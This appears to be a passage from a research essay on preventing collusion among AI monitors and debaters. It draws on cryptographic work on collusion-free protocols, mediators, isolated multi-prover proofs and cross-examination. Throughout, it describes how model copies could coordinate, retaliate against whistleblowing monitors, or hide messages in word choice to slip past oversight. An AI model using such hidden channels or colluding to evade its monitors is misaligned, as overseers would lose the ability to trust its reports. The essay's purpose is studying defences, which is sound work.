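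Training reward has one advantage over money, which is that models normally can't change each other's training scores. The two clouds could copy the client's method because they had money and smart contracts too. This advantage disappears when the developer lets models grade one another. Under the scores in the table above, if a partner broke their agreement, a monitor could punish it by reporting a warning on every later repair. The partner could then earn at most 1 point per repair, while the monitor would earn 9 whenever the partner reported "clean", so retaliating would not hurt the monitor. The developer could prevent this retaliation by erasing the monitors' memory between repairs, or by scoring them against an engineer's findings instead of each other's reports.

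### Whether copies can bind each other more easily than companies

Copies of one model that share a hidden aim need no side contract if the aim outweighs their own scores, because reporting the others would raise a copy's score but damage the aim. In the terms of Dziembowski and colleagues, these copies are a single adversary that already holds enough shares, the case their scheme excludes. Copies that reason alike may also coordinate without any agreement.

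But if each copy cares only about its own score on the current task, the copies have a reason to betray each other, and they would find it harder than companies to prevent this. A copy without money can't pay into a retaliation contract. If its memory ends with the task, it also can't reward or punish another copy later, much as a client who wants a single favour can't leave a deposit with the servers forever. But the company can't deter such copies with later penalties either, because they don't care what happens after the task. Any reward for whistleblowing would also have to arrive before the task ends.

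Monitors from different developers resemble the two clouds more closely than copies of one model do, because they are less likely to share a hidden aim. Rewarding them for reporting collusion is therefore more promising. They could still bind each other to collude if they controlled blockchain accounts, as an AI agent that makes payments for its users might. A company that relies on such rewards would have to keep its monitors from controlling money or each other's scores, since they could use either to retaliate against a monitor that reports.

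## Removing the hidden channels inside a protocol

Penalties are meant to make collusion unprofitable, but colluders can still communicate. Some cryptographers have instead tried to take away their means of communicating. Ordinary MPC doesn't attempt this because it assumes that a single adversary controls all the corrupt parties, so they don't need secret messages to coordinate.

Two poker players who tell each other their cards gain a large and illegal advantage. In 1985 the cryptographer Claude Crépeau asked whether a protocol for playing poker at a distance could remove this advantage. Lepinski, Micali and shelat gave the first general answer in *Collusion-Free Protocols* (2005).

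Auctions have the same problem. Alwen, shelat and Visconti, in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, give the example of a US Federal Communications Commission radio spectrum auction in which bidders got around the rules against collusion by signalling to each other through the auction itself. Bidders might prefer an MPC protocol because an insider at the commission could leak their bids. But the protocol might also give them a new way to signal, which would make it worse than the trusted auctioneer it replaced.

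### Why secure protocols leave room for hidden messages

A hidden channel is a way to pass information inside messages that look ordinary. It requires only that a party have some choice about what to send. If the rules allow a thousand different messages at some step, a party can pick one that means something to an accomplice. When honest parties pick at random, nobody else can tell that this choice was deliberate.

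Lepinski and colleagues combine two known results. Nobody can detect hidden messages if the visible ones contain enough randomness, and every secure protocol needs a lot of randomness. For example, the random shares that hid Ana's salary could also have hidden a message to Ben. Hidden messages in a secure protocol therefore can't be detected, but Lepinski and colleagues show that they can sometimes be prevented.

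Fractions roughly illustrate two ways to remove a hidden channel. A player who has to announce one half can write 1/2, 2/4 or 3/6, and can use that choice to send a message. One remedy is to accept only fractions in lowest terms, which leaves a single way to write each number. The other is for an intermediary to multiply the top and bottom by the same random number before passing the fraction on. If the arithmetic is modulo 11, so that counting goes from 0 to 10 and then returns to 0, and the random number is picked from 1 to 10, all ten versions of the fraction are equally likely, whichever one the player wrote.

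### Players who can reach only the referee

The 2005 protocol uses the first remedy. Its definition of security uses the usual ideal world with an incorruptible referee, but each player sits in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. A player can send the referee a move or quit the game, and hears back only what the rules entitle that player to know. A protocol is collusion-free if corrupt players can achieve no more by running it than they could in this ideal world.

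Players can still collude to some extent. In poker, everyone hears about a bet, so an accomplice may learn something from its size. The definition permits this because the game itself provides the opportunity. It also permits players to talk before they enter the cages and after they leave.

In simplified form, the definition says that for any set $C$ of corrupt players and any strategies they use in the protocol, there are strategies for caged players and an efficient function $f$ such that

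$$\{\text{view}_c\}_{c \in C} \approx f\big(\{\text{out}_c\}_{c \in C}\big).$$

The left side is everything the corrupt players see in the real protocol. On the right side, $f$ combines what the caged players report after the game. Without $f$, the definition would be too strict, because all real players see identical broadcast messages, and simulators in separate cages couldn't all produce the same ones. Kamara and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating each party's record on its own, but using $f$ extends the guarantee to players who share what they saw afterwards.

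### Fixing the random choices before the cards arrive

The protocol has two phases. In the first, the players jointly generate all the random numbers and keys they will need. Colluders can hide messages in this phase, but nobody has any cards yet, so they can only tell each other things they could have agreed on before the game.

In the second phase, the players play the game and send every message by public broadcast. Their random choices are already fixed, so each move has exactly one acceptable message. The other players can't predict that message, but they can check it, because it comes with a proof that the sender followed the rules. An ordinary proof would need fresh randomness, which the sender could use to hide a message. Lepinski and colleagues therefore use a kind that allows only one valid proof. If a player sends anything else, the honest players abort.

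This would fail if players could choose their own secret keys. Ana could tell Ben her key before the game, and he could read her cards from her correct messages. Each key therefore depends on unpredictable strings from all the other players, which arrive in sealed envelopes at the end of the first phase. Everyone has to put their envelopes on the table before anyone may open one, so Ana can't put what she reads into an envelope for Ben. If at least one player is honest, Ben doesn't know at least one of the strings that Ana's key depends on.

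Lepinski and colleagues prove that such a protocol exists for every finite game in which all players see each move. The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Poker meets the conditions because players bet openly and everyone can see which of the five cards each player exchanges.

### Three games that no such protocol can handle

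Lepinski and colleagues also show that the envelopes, the finite length and the public moves are all necessary. They use a small game in which the referee privately shows Ana three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Ana then publicly guesses the colour of the first card, Ben the second and Carla the third. Suppose Ana and Ben collude. If they sit in cages and Ana always guesses correctly, Ben learns nothing about his card from her guess, so he is right only half the time.

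Without envelopes, Ana and Ben can agree on random numbers in advance and run identical programs. Both programs receive every broadcast message, so they always have the same information. Ben learns his card as soon as Ana does, and both guess correctly every time.

In a game without a fixed end, Ana can use her public guesses to tell Ben what was in her envelopes, a little in each round. The envelopes contain a limited amount of information, so Ben eventually knows everything she knows. In a finite game, long enough keys prevent this, because the moves can reveal only a useless fragment of them.

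With private moves, the guess becomes a hidden channel. If Ana guesses in secret, a referee can keep her choice from Ben. In a protocol, she has to send a message that depends on her guess to someone other than a referee. Ben can see that message even if he can't decode it, so Ana can signal to him by choosing her guess for the message it produces.

A slight change to the rules of poker is enough to cause this problem. A player can exchange any of 32 combinations of cards, counting none and all five. Suppose the rules change so that the other players learn only how many cards the player exchanged, not which ones. Protocols that are secure against a single adversary exist for both versions, but only the ordinary version has a collusion-free one. The change gives colluders more opportunity because the other players can't check which cards were exchanged.

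Even a collusion-free protocol can't stop colluders from agreeing on a strategy beforehand. It also can't block signals sent outside the protocol, such as the winking, coughing and message timing that Lepinski and colleagues mention. Corrupt players can still cheat individually, and the protocol only prevents them from using it to coordinate their cheating.

### A mediator that adds randomness

Envelopes work only when people can meet. Alwen and colleagues point out that even then, somebody would have to control every detail, including the envelopes' markings and temperature. Their 2008 paper uses the second remedy instead. All messages pass through a mediator, which adds fresh randomness to them to remove anything hidden in the sender's choices, without reading the secrets in the messages.

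The parties have to trust the mediator only to prevent collusion. A corrupt mediator can carry messages between colluders, but the protocol is still about as secure as ordinary MPC. Alwen and colleagues argue that this suits an organisation like the communications commission, which wants to prevent collusion but might employ someone willing to leak a bid.

Their first protocols covered only two basic two-party tasks. A year later, *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, showed how to convert an ordinary MPC protocol for any task into a collusion-free one.

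1. The mediator and the party whose turn it is carry out a small secure computation, which gives the mediator that party's next message in the ordinary protocol.
2. The mediator sends each of the other parties a freshly sealed copy that they can't open. Later computations use these copies as inputs.
3. At the end, the mediator carries out another secure computation with each party, and the party learns its result.

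The parties never see each other's messages, so they can't find anything hidden in them. But they might still signal by choosing when to quit. In the 2008 model, a party could convey about $\log_2 r$ bits this way in a protocol with $r$ rounds, or ten bits for 1,024 rounds. The later protocol reduces this to one bit. If a party quits, the mediator continues with dummy messages, and the others find out only at the end that somebody quit, without learning who or when.

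A dishonest mediator could also divide the parties into groups and run a separate computation with each. To prevent this, the parties must either know each other's public keys from a reliable source or trust the mediator to behave honestly while they set up the keys.

A similar arrangement has been used without cryptography. According to Alwen and colleagues, the Israeli health fund Maccabi once held an auction in which it put the bidding insurance companies in separate rooms, searched the participants for phones, and had an auctioneer walk from room to room to collect bids. A server could have replaced the auctioneer.

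### When colluders also have an outside channel

The health fund could search people for phones, but in other settings colluders may have another way to communicate. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) showed that a collusion-free protocol can then let them communicate more than that other channel carries. Suppose a mediator will store a 256-bit message from Ana, give her a random 128-bit password, and hand the message to Ben if he supplies the password. Ben has practically no chance of guessing the password, so the protocol is still collusion-free. But if Ana can send Ben 128 bits some other way, such as through a second protocol running at the same time, she can send him the password, and he can use it to get the 256-bit message.

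Alwen and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, collusion preservation. A protocol has this property if colluders with a given outside channel can communicate no more through the protocol than they could with the same channel and the referee. The paper gives a mediated protocol that achieves this for almost any task. The protocol hides even which step the computation has reached, because corrupt parties could use that information to coordinate.

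The paper also shows that the mediator is hard to replace with something simpler. Any means of communication that supports collusion-preserving protocols for every task must keep the parties as isolated as the task requires, add its own randomness, and be adjustable to the task. Ordinary networks and plain broadcast channels don't meet these requirements.

Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2020), in *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, use a broadcast channel but give each party a small tamper-resistant device. As Lu (2022) explains in *Security and Privacy of Incentive-Driven Mechanisms*, each device encrypts and signs its owner's input, using random numbers that the owner can neither see nor choose. One device then decrypts all the inputs, computes the results and encrypts them for the other parties. Each device handles a session only once, because otherwise its owner could try several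 inputs and send whichever encrypted message suited an accomplice. This restriction also makes private moves possible.

However, a party can still announce its cards in plain words on the broadcast channel. Everyone would notice that the device hadn't signed the message, but the accomplice would already have heard it. The guarantee therefore holds only if nobody breaks off the protocol, and Ciampi and colleagues add a financial penalty for anyone who does.

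If somebody compromises the devices, another version of the protocol still protects honest parties' inputs and identifies anyone who aborts. Lu notes that mediated protocols can't identify who aborted when the mediator is corrupt, because nobody can tell whether a party stopped replying or the mediator discarded its reply.

| Method | What blocks hidden messages | What people must trust to prevent collusion | Main limitation |
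|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes (2005) | One acceptable message for each move | The envelopes and at least one player | Covers only finite games with public moves |
| Mediator (2008 and 2009) | Fresh randomness in whatever the parties receive | The mediator | Assumes no outside channel |
| Mediator (2012) | Parties see only their own inputs and results | The mediator | Leaves any outside channel open |
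| Devices (2020) | Random numbers that the parties can't see or choose | The devices and the penalty | A party willing to pay can still send a message |

### Debate has no single correct statement

None of these protocols carries over directly to a debate in ordinary language. A debater can object in many ways that a passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali, and no rule makes one of them the correct wording. If a statement has 30 places where either of two words would do equally well, it has $2^{30}$ acceptable versions, or about a billion. The choice among them can carry 30 bits, and Schroeder de Witt's argument about strategic senders implies that colluders may need only one bit.

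The definition of collusion-freeness is also less useful here. It requires that a protocol add no communication beyond what the game provides, but a debate consists of communication. Even if two debaters could communicate only through an honest referee who read out each statement word for word, they could collude using a code they had agreed on earlier, and the debate would still satisfy the definition.

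How much a hidden channel matters depends on what the systems would need to tell each other to collude. Two debaters see the same question and the same statements. If they are copies of one model, training may also have given them a common strategy, which amounts to a prior agreement. A hidden channel would be more useful to an AI system that repairs software and would have to tell a colluding reviewer which flaw to overlook.

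### What a correct verdict leaves open

Some of this freedom remains even when the statements are only numbers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a form of debate, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, about the result of a long computation that involves chance. At each step, one debater estimates the probability of the next result, and the other accepts or disputes the estimate. A dispute ends the debate, and the judge settles the dispute by checking that one step.

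Holland and colleagues ask what else the judge might learn. In their informal example, two debaters argue over whether a bridge is unsafe, and one also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. That debater can win with accurate evidence that also points to poor maintenance. The verdict is correct, but the transcript also contains information the judge didn't ask for.

In the mathematical version, the judge has to tolerate small errors, because even honest debaters estimate the probabilities from samples. A debater can therefore lean slightly in one direction throughout the debate, depending on some hidden fact. Let $\Delta$ be the size of the lean, $T$ the number of rounds, and $h$ the judge's initial uncertainty about the fact, measured in bits. The judge's view of the debate then discloses an amount of information

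$$\Psi = \Omega\big(h \cdot \min\{1, \Delta^2 T\}\big),$$

which means at least a constant fraction of the expression in brackets. For a fixed lean, this lower bound grows linearly with the number of rounds until it reaches a constant share of the whole uncertainty.

The debater's chance of winning hardly changes as long as $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is at least 150 and reflects how sensitive the computation is to small errors. The lean must then be below 1/2,400, like that of a coin that lands heads 50.04 percent of the time. With a lean this small, the formula guarantees substantial disclosure only after millions of rounds. That is far more rounds than a person would read, though a large computation could run that long. Arguments in ordinary language allow much more freedom than this, but nobody has an equivalent formula for them.

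These findings are about disclosure to the judge, not collusion between debaters. Holland and colleagues assume an honest opponent who disputes any estimate that looks wrong. A colluding opponent could probably extract the information more easily than the judge, because the opponent sees every estimate, while the judge sees only the results drawn from the estimates unless there is a dispute.

As a partial defence, Holland and colleagues also let the opponent challenge a persistent lean over the last $W$ rounds. The judge re-estimates each of those steps and averages the differences, which mostly cancels random errors but leaves a steady lean. When the claim is true, an honest debater still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while one whose lean is at least $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ wins less than 1 percent of the time.

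A window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a lean of $1/(16d)$, and catching one half that size takes 1,024 rounds. The judge's work grows slightly faster than the window's length. Extending the window to the entire debate would make the judge repeat every step of the computation, the work the debate was supposed to save. The check also targets only a steady lean, and Holland and colleagues don't claim that it keeps the rest of the transcript free of unwanted information.

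### Restricting what the systems may write

Holland and colleagues also suggest changing the precision of the estimates, though they warn that this could affect whether the verdict is correct. Rounding would reduce the number of acceptable messages, though not to one, as in the poker protocol. For some monitoring tasks, a company could allow only one. Suppose a monitor that finds a fault in repaired software has to name a test that the program fails. If the program fails 32 tests, the monitor's choice among them can carry five bits of hidden information. If it has to name the first failing test on a fixed list, there is only one right answer, and an engineer can check it by running the tests up to that point.

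Under this restriction, a monitor cannot report a flaw that none of the tests covers, and those are the flaws for which a capable monitor is most useful. Adding a comment box would restore the hidden channel. The company could send the comments only to an engineer and show other AI systems only the name of the test. That would keep the explanation but take more of the engineer's time. Even a one-word verdict leaves the monitor free to choose which answer to give if nobody can check it.

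In debate, a form could require each debater to name one claim by the opponent and quote a passage from an agreed source that contradicts it. Debaters could no longer choose their wording, but they could still choose the claim and the passage. The form would also rule out objections that depend on reasoning rather than a source, such as the point that two clauses in a contract are harmless separately but harmful together.

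### Having a trusted system rewrite the messages

A language model that paraphrases every statement would be the counterpart of a mediator. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested this on 104 AI-written answers that carried hidden messages in their choice of words. When the defence rewrote every answer, the receiver could no longer recover the full message in 103 cases. When it rewrote only the answers flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms, it prevented full recovery in just one case. A more sensitive detector gave better protection but altered 35 of 104 answers that had no hidden message.

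The cryptographic mediator avoids this problem because it treats every message the same way, without having to identify suspicious ones. The experiment gives a practical reason to do the same with language, at least against the codes that Dimgba and Williams tried. They caution that a receiver who can't recover a complete message may still learn part of it. Randomised rewriting had no lasting advantage over a fixed method in their small trial, but the simulated attackers could only choose from a list of existing codes. Attackers who could study a fixed rewriter and design a code around it might do better.

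Paraphrasing cannot remove a signal carried by the content it preserves, however much randomness it adds. In a cryptographic protocol, the rules specify exactly which part of a message is content, so the mediator can randomise everything else. In an argument, a debater's choice of example may be the most persuasive part, a signal to an accomplice, or both. The rewriter can remove such a signal only by removing the example, which may destroy the argument.

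The rewriter also requires more trust than a cryptographic mediator. A corrupt mediator can help colluders talk but can't read anyone's input or falsify the result. A rewriter has to read every argument, and a corrupt one could weaken one side's case in a way neither debater could prove to the judge. Choosing an honest rewriter poses the same dilemma as choosing an AI monitor, since a weak one may misunderstand a technical argument and a strong one is no easier to trust than the debaters.

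One way to limit the damage is to show the judge the original statements and give the opposing debater only the paraphrases. The judge would then see the full argument, and a corrupt rewriter could mislead the opponent but not alter what the judge reads. The same intermediary could release all statements at fixed times and insert a standard reply when a debater fails to answer, which would remove signals from timing and silence with little downside. But debaters often need to challenge each other's exact words, and a dishonest debater could blame any contradiction on the rewriter.

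## Cross-examining copies that cannot communicate

Nobody can remove every signal from an argument, but an overseer can sometimes prevent colluders from receiving each other's messages. This condition, called isolation, restricts only communication during questioning, so it can hold even when every party is dishonest and they all share a goal.

### Two suspects in separate rooms

*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) compares its proof system to a police interrogation. Two suspects have prepared a joint alibi, and the interrogator questions them in separate rooms. They can't foresee the questions or hear each other's answers, so a false story is likely to produce a contradiction.

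In the formal version, the suspects are provers with unlimited computing power and a shared supply of random numbers. The interrogator is a verifier capable of only modest computation. Once the questions begin, neither prover can send the other a message or see the other's conversation with the verifier. Two provers are enough, since adding others doesn't let the verifier check more kinds of claims.

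Cryptographers could already seal a secret in a digital envelope, but only by assuming that certain calculations are hard to reverse. Ben-Or and colleagues replaced that unproven assumption with a physical one, that the provers are isolated from each other. Suppose the provers, Ana and Ben, share a random number $r$, which is 0, 1 or 2. Carla, the verifier, tosses a coin and tells only Ana the result. To seal a bit $m$, Ana sends $m + r$ for heads or $m - r$ for tails, modulo 3. Carla learns nothing about $m$ because she doesn't know $r$.

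To open the envelope, Ben tells Carla $r$. To change the bit, he has to give a false number, either one higher or one lower than $r$. The coin determines which one works, and Ben hasn't seen the coin, so he succeeds at most half the time. If Ana seals the same bit ten times, Ben has less than one chance in a thousand of changing all ten.

### Catching a false colouring

Suppose Ana and Ben claim they can colour the points of a network red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, Carla picks a line at random and asks Ana for the colours of both ends. She then picks one end at random and asks Ben for its colour. She accepts if Ana's two colours differ and Ben's answer matches Ana's.

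The claim is false for a network of four points, W, X, Y and Z, in which a line joins every pair. It has six lines, and its four points would need four colours. Ben hears about only one point per round, so his answers amount to a fixed colouring, in which at least one line has two ends of the same colour. Carla picks that line with a probability of at least 1/6. If Ana gives its ends the same colour, Carla rejects immediately. If Ana gives them different colours, at least one of them disagrees with Ben's colouring, and Carla has at least an even chance of asking him about that end. The probability of catching them in one round is therefore at least

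$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

Ana and Ben can keep the risk to exactly 1/12. Ben colours W red, X green, Y blue and Z red. Ana does the same, except that she calls Z green when Carla asks about the line from W to Z. Carla catches them only if she picks that line and asks Ben about Z. Using their shared random numbers to switch between colourings doesn't help, because the same argument applies to every colouring.

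The chance that they survive 60 rounds is at most $(11/12)^{60}$, or about 0.5 percent. This holds even if they confer between rounds, because the limit on cheating in each round doesn't depend on what they said to each other before it. Babai, Fortnow and Lund make the same point about a similar test in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. Carla only has to keep them apart while a round is in progress.

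But Carla will never catch them if Ben learns which line she asked Ana about. Ana and Ben can agree beforehand on two different colours for each of the six lines, and Ben can then always match Ana's answer. Three lines meet at each point, so Ana could defeat the test completely by sending Ben less than two bits of information.

### What isolation adds to a verifier's power

Computer scientists measure the value of isolation by the kinds of problems it lets a verifier check. They sort these problems into classes, three of which matter here.

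- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves.
- NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. Suppose a page of rules describes a network of $2^{100}$ points. A valid colouring would prove that three colours are enough, but nobody could write it down.
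- RE contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can eventually confirm, with no limit on how long it takes. An example is whether a program ever stops. If it does, running it will confirm this, but if it is still running after a thousand years, it might yet stop.

| Provers | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|
| One prover, or several that talk freely | PSPACE |
| Two isolated provers that share random numbers | NEXP |
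| Isolated provers that also share entangled particles | RE |

Babai and colleagues proved that two isolated provers reach NEXP, which researchers believe is much larger than PSPACE. They explain that a single prover can fit later answers to earlier questions, but a prover who hears only one question can't, so its answers might as well have been written down before the questioning began. Carla can therefore ask Ana a hundred questions and repeat one of them, chosen at random, to Ben. If even one of Ana's answers differs from the one Ben would give, Carla has at least one chance in a hundred of noticing, and she can repeat the whole test until a cheat almost certainly fails.

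Random checks alone wouldn't be enough for a large network. If only one of its 1,000 lines is wrong, Carla may catch the provers in only one round out of 2,000, so she would need about 9,200 rounds to bring their chance of escaping detection below 1 percent. With $2^{100}$ points, she would almost certainly never find the bad line. Babai and colleagues solve this with polynomials like those in Shamir's secret-sharing method. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at few inputs, so provers who defend a false claim about one polynomial will probably have to make another false claim about a simpler one. The claims get simpler until Carla can check one with a few values.

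Measurements of entangled particles can be more closely correlated than shared random numbers allow, although nobody can use them to send a message. Entanglement helps dishonest provers cheat, but it also lets honest provers pass tests they otherwise could not. With suitable tests, it helps the verifier more than it helps the cheating provers.

### Keeping provers apart by distance

Cheating provers won't stay isolated just because they are asked to. One way to enforce isolation uses the speed of light. Carla sends two assistants to places 300 kilometres apart, a distance light covers in a millisecond, and puts one prover near each. The assistants ask their questions at the same moment and accept only answers that arrive within a millisecond, before either question can affect the answer to the other.

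*Quantum Advantage in Proof Systems Without Entanglement* (Agaram, Spooner and Zheng, 2026) works out which arrangements are good enough. The answer depends on a ball around each assistant whose radius is the distance to the nearest honest prover. The assistant can't demand answers faster than that prover could give them, so a cheating prover anywhere in the ball can also answer in time. If there are two balls that don't overlap or touch, the arrangement can check everything in NEXP. If every pair overlaps or touches, it can check only PSPACE, the same as with a single prover.

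For example, if each honest prover is 50 kilometres from its assistant, the two balls are far apart. If each is 150 kilometres away, the balls meet halfway between the assistants. A single cheat at that midpoint can hear both questions and answer both on time. (These results are for ordinary messages. Quantum messages can do better in some arrangements, because cheats can't copy them.)

This method doesn't suit language models. Agaram and colleagues assume that provers compute instantly, but if a model took a second to answer, the two sites would have to be more than 300,000 kilometres apart, most of the way to the moon. An AI company has to rely on its control of the computers to keep the copies from communicating.

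### When the verifier carries the message

Even perfectly separated provers can communicate if the verifier passes messages between them. Crépeau and Yang's *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* calls this contamination and illustrates it with a deliberately ridiculous protocol. Carla, the verifier, sends Ana a random string, and Ana replies with a string of her choice. Carla forwards Ana's reply to the other prover, Ben, and accepts if he can tell her the original string. Ana can reply with the string she received, so Ben can learn it from Carla even though the provers are isolated from each other.

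A verifier can also help provers coordinate without carrying any message between them. Suppose Ana and Ben each put a bit into a box and each get a random bit back. The bits they receive differ if both put in a 1 and match otherwise. Neither learns what the other put in. Without the box, they could produce this pattern only three times in four. Provers with such a box could break the kind of envelope that Ben-Or and colleagues designed, and a careless verifier might act as the box.

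Most published protocols avoid contamination because the verifier picks all the questions in advance. To prevent it, Crépeau and Yang give each prover a separate verifier. These verifiers don't talk to each other. At the end, another verifier, who can't send messages to anyone, reads their records and decides.

*Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Yang, 2013) describes a rule that a single verifier can follow. Carla labels everything Ana tells her "Ana only" and everything Ben tells her "Ben only", and her own random choices may go to anyone. If she writes a message that draws on several others, she may send it only to people who could have received all of them. The rule would forbid forwarding Ana's string to Ben, but it would allow Carla to tell Ben which line she asked Ana about, because she chose the line at random herself. So besides following the rule, Carla must make sure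 that her questions don't reveal each other.

### Imitating isolation with encryption

If there is only one prover, Carla could encrypt her question about the line under one key and her question about the point under another, and send both to Ana. With fully homomorphic encryption, Ana can compute encrypted answers without reading the questions. Aiello and colleagues suggested this method in 2000 but did not prove it secure, and other researchers soon showed that it might not be.

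*How to Delegate Computations* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, 2013) explains what encryption does and doesn't guarantee. If Ana's answer about the line revealed anything about the point, somebody with only the first key could decrypt that answer and learn about a question encrypted under the second key, which would break the encryption. But the two answers may still be correlated in a way nobody could detect without both keys.

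This kind of correlation would defeat the colouring test. Suppose one person gives both answers, picking two different colours at random for the ends of the line and repeating the matching end's colour for the point. Each answer alone is random and reveals nothing about the other question, yet Carla always accepts. Kalai and colleagues describe the same cheat for a similar colouring test. Secure encryption alone doesn't rule it out.

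Kalai and colleagues therefore designed a proof system that withstands every correlation of this kind, and proved that a single prover can safely take the place of several if the encryption is strong enough. Such a system is less powerful, since it can check only problems solvable in exponential time, a class called EXP that lies between PSPACE and NEXP. For a computation of $t$ steps, the verifier's work grows roughly with the length of the input and hardly at all with $t$.

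An operator who controls the computer running an AI model can take the simpler option of asking the second question in a new session.

### Questioning copies of a debater

Cross-examination uses isolation in debate. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, which spills over the side.

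"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The ice alone does displace more water as it sinks, but the ice and air together displace the same amount as before, so nothing spills. If the honest debater challenges the claim about displacement, the opponent can say it meant only the ice. If the honest debater challenges the claim that water spills, the opponent can say it meant both. This switch is hard to explain to a judge when each argument is limited to 250 characters.

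The honest debater can instead ask an earlier copy of the opponent, in up to 200 characters, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, just as Ben doesn't know which line Ana has coloured. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater quotes this to the judge and attacks the claim that water spills. If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases.

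Answering at random doesn't help the dishonest debater much. The rules let a debater put the same question to about ten fresh copies. If each of ten copies chooses between the two meanings with equal probability, there is a 99.8 percent chance that at least two disagree. A copy could also refuse to answer, but the honest debater can then show the judge the refusal. Barnes and colleagues hope this will be enough, but they consider it possible that a dishonest debater could still win through some mixture of evasion and inconsistency.

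A dishonest debater could also misuse the rule that lets debaters choose which of the ten answers to show. Suppose an honest model answers carelessly 2 percent of the time. Ten attempts would then have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one careless answer, and the judge would see only that one. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this problem, but the judge would have more to read.

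### From PSPACE to NEXP

Without cross-examination, an ideal debate can settle problems in PSPACE. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) steps. The dishonest debater describes the computer's memory at the beginning, middle and end, and the honest debater says which half contains an error. They divide that half the same way. After 40 divisions, one step is left, which the judge can check.

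This works only if the descriptions are precise. If the memory is too large to describe in the transcript, the dishonest debater can give a vague account of the middle and later interpret it to suit whichever half is being challenged.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy from the start of the debate for any single bit of the memory at any step. The copy has no information about which steps the debate has since narrowed to, so its answers amount to a fixed record of all trillion steps. If the final result is wrong, the record must contain an error, and the honest debater can use the record to find the faulty step. Such a record can serve as a proof too long to write down, which is how cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

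An honest debater also has an advantage over Carla, who picks lines at random. Someone who knew Ana and Ben's strategy could catch them in one round by asking Ana about the line from W to Z and Ben about Z.

But the theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. If an honest debater knows that the trillion steps contain an error but not where it is, and picks a half at random each time, it has about one chance in a trillion of reaching the faulty step.

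### Tossing a coin with separate copies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore look for protocols in which the honest debater needs little more work than the original computation. If the computation doesn't involve chance, one debater can write out every step, the other can point to a mistake, and the judge can check that step.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also calls this cross-examination, although the method needs no separate copies, because a debater cannot change answers already in the written record. For a computation of about a million simple logical operations, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 to locate the disputed operation, and three for its result and two inputs.

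Separate copies become useful when the computation involves chance, such as when it depends on human judgements that vary. In an example from the 2023 paper, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so one debater, here called the proposer, estimates the probability that a person would see a flaw. The debaters then toss a weighted coin to decide how the review continues. The other debater, the critic, can dispute the estimate.

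Suppose the estimate is 40 percent. The debaters toss the coin as follows.

1. The proposer asks an independent copy of the critic for a random number between 0 and 1.
2. The critic asks an independent copy of the proposer for another.
3. They add the two numbers and drop anything before the decimal point. If the result is 0.4 or less, the review treats the study as flawed.

If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.75, they add up to 1.37. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.37, so the study counts as flawed. If the copy that chose 0.75 had seen the 0.62, it could have chosen 0.9 instead, which would have made the result 0.52 and kept the study in. When neither copy sees the other's number, the result is random as long as one of them is honest, so isolation replaces the sealed envelopes used in an ordinary coin toss.

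The protocol also removes the advantage of quitting, which let Ben win a fair coin toss three times in four. A critic can stop the debate after an unfavourable result, but the judge then collects human judgements of that study and decides for the proposer if the proposer's estimate was accurate. Isolation doesn't prevent the proposer from slanting its estimates slightly to convey something else, as Holland and colleagues showed.

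Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins with a probability of at least 60 percent, which can be raised by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but the constants in the proof are far from practical. Settling one dispute would take about 20 million judgements, even for a computation that doesn't magnify small errors in those judgements.

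### Why identical weights do no harm

A committee of five monitors built on two models has, in effect, only two members, because copies of a model share its aims and flaws. Questioning isolated copies doesn't have this weakness, since the bound of 1/12 already allows for provers that run identical programs, share random numbers and want to deceive Carla. Copies of one model can't be worse than such provers, whatever training has taught them.

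Identical weights can even help the honest debater. The argument for NEXP assumes that the honest debater knows how the opponent's copies will answer, or at least how often they will give each answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the two debaters are copies of each other. An honest debater built on a different model might not predict the answers as well.

Barnes and colleagues also see a possible problem with training the copies, separate from collusion. Cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They suspect that such a game has no stable solution, so training might produce strange or erratic behaviour.

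Consistent answers can still be false. Carla also checks that the two ends of a line differ in colour, and for a false claim, every consistent colouring breaks this rule somewhere. If an overseer asks two copies only whether a software repair is safe, both can say yes without contradicting each other or anything else. The overseer has to ask about details that a false answer would get wrong, such as the values the repaired program stores at two neighbouring steps. Copies that honestly believe the same falsehood will also agree, so questioning them separately exposes the mistake only if it conflicts with something the overseer can check.

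### What an operator has to keep apart

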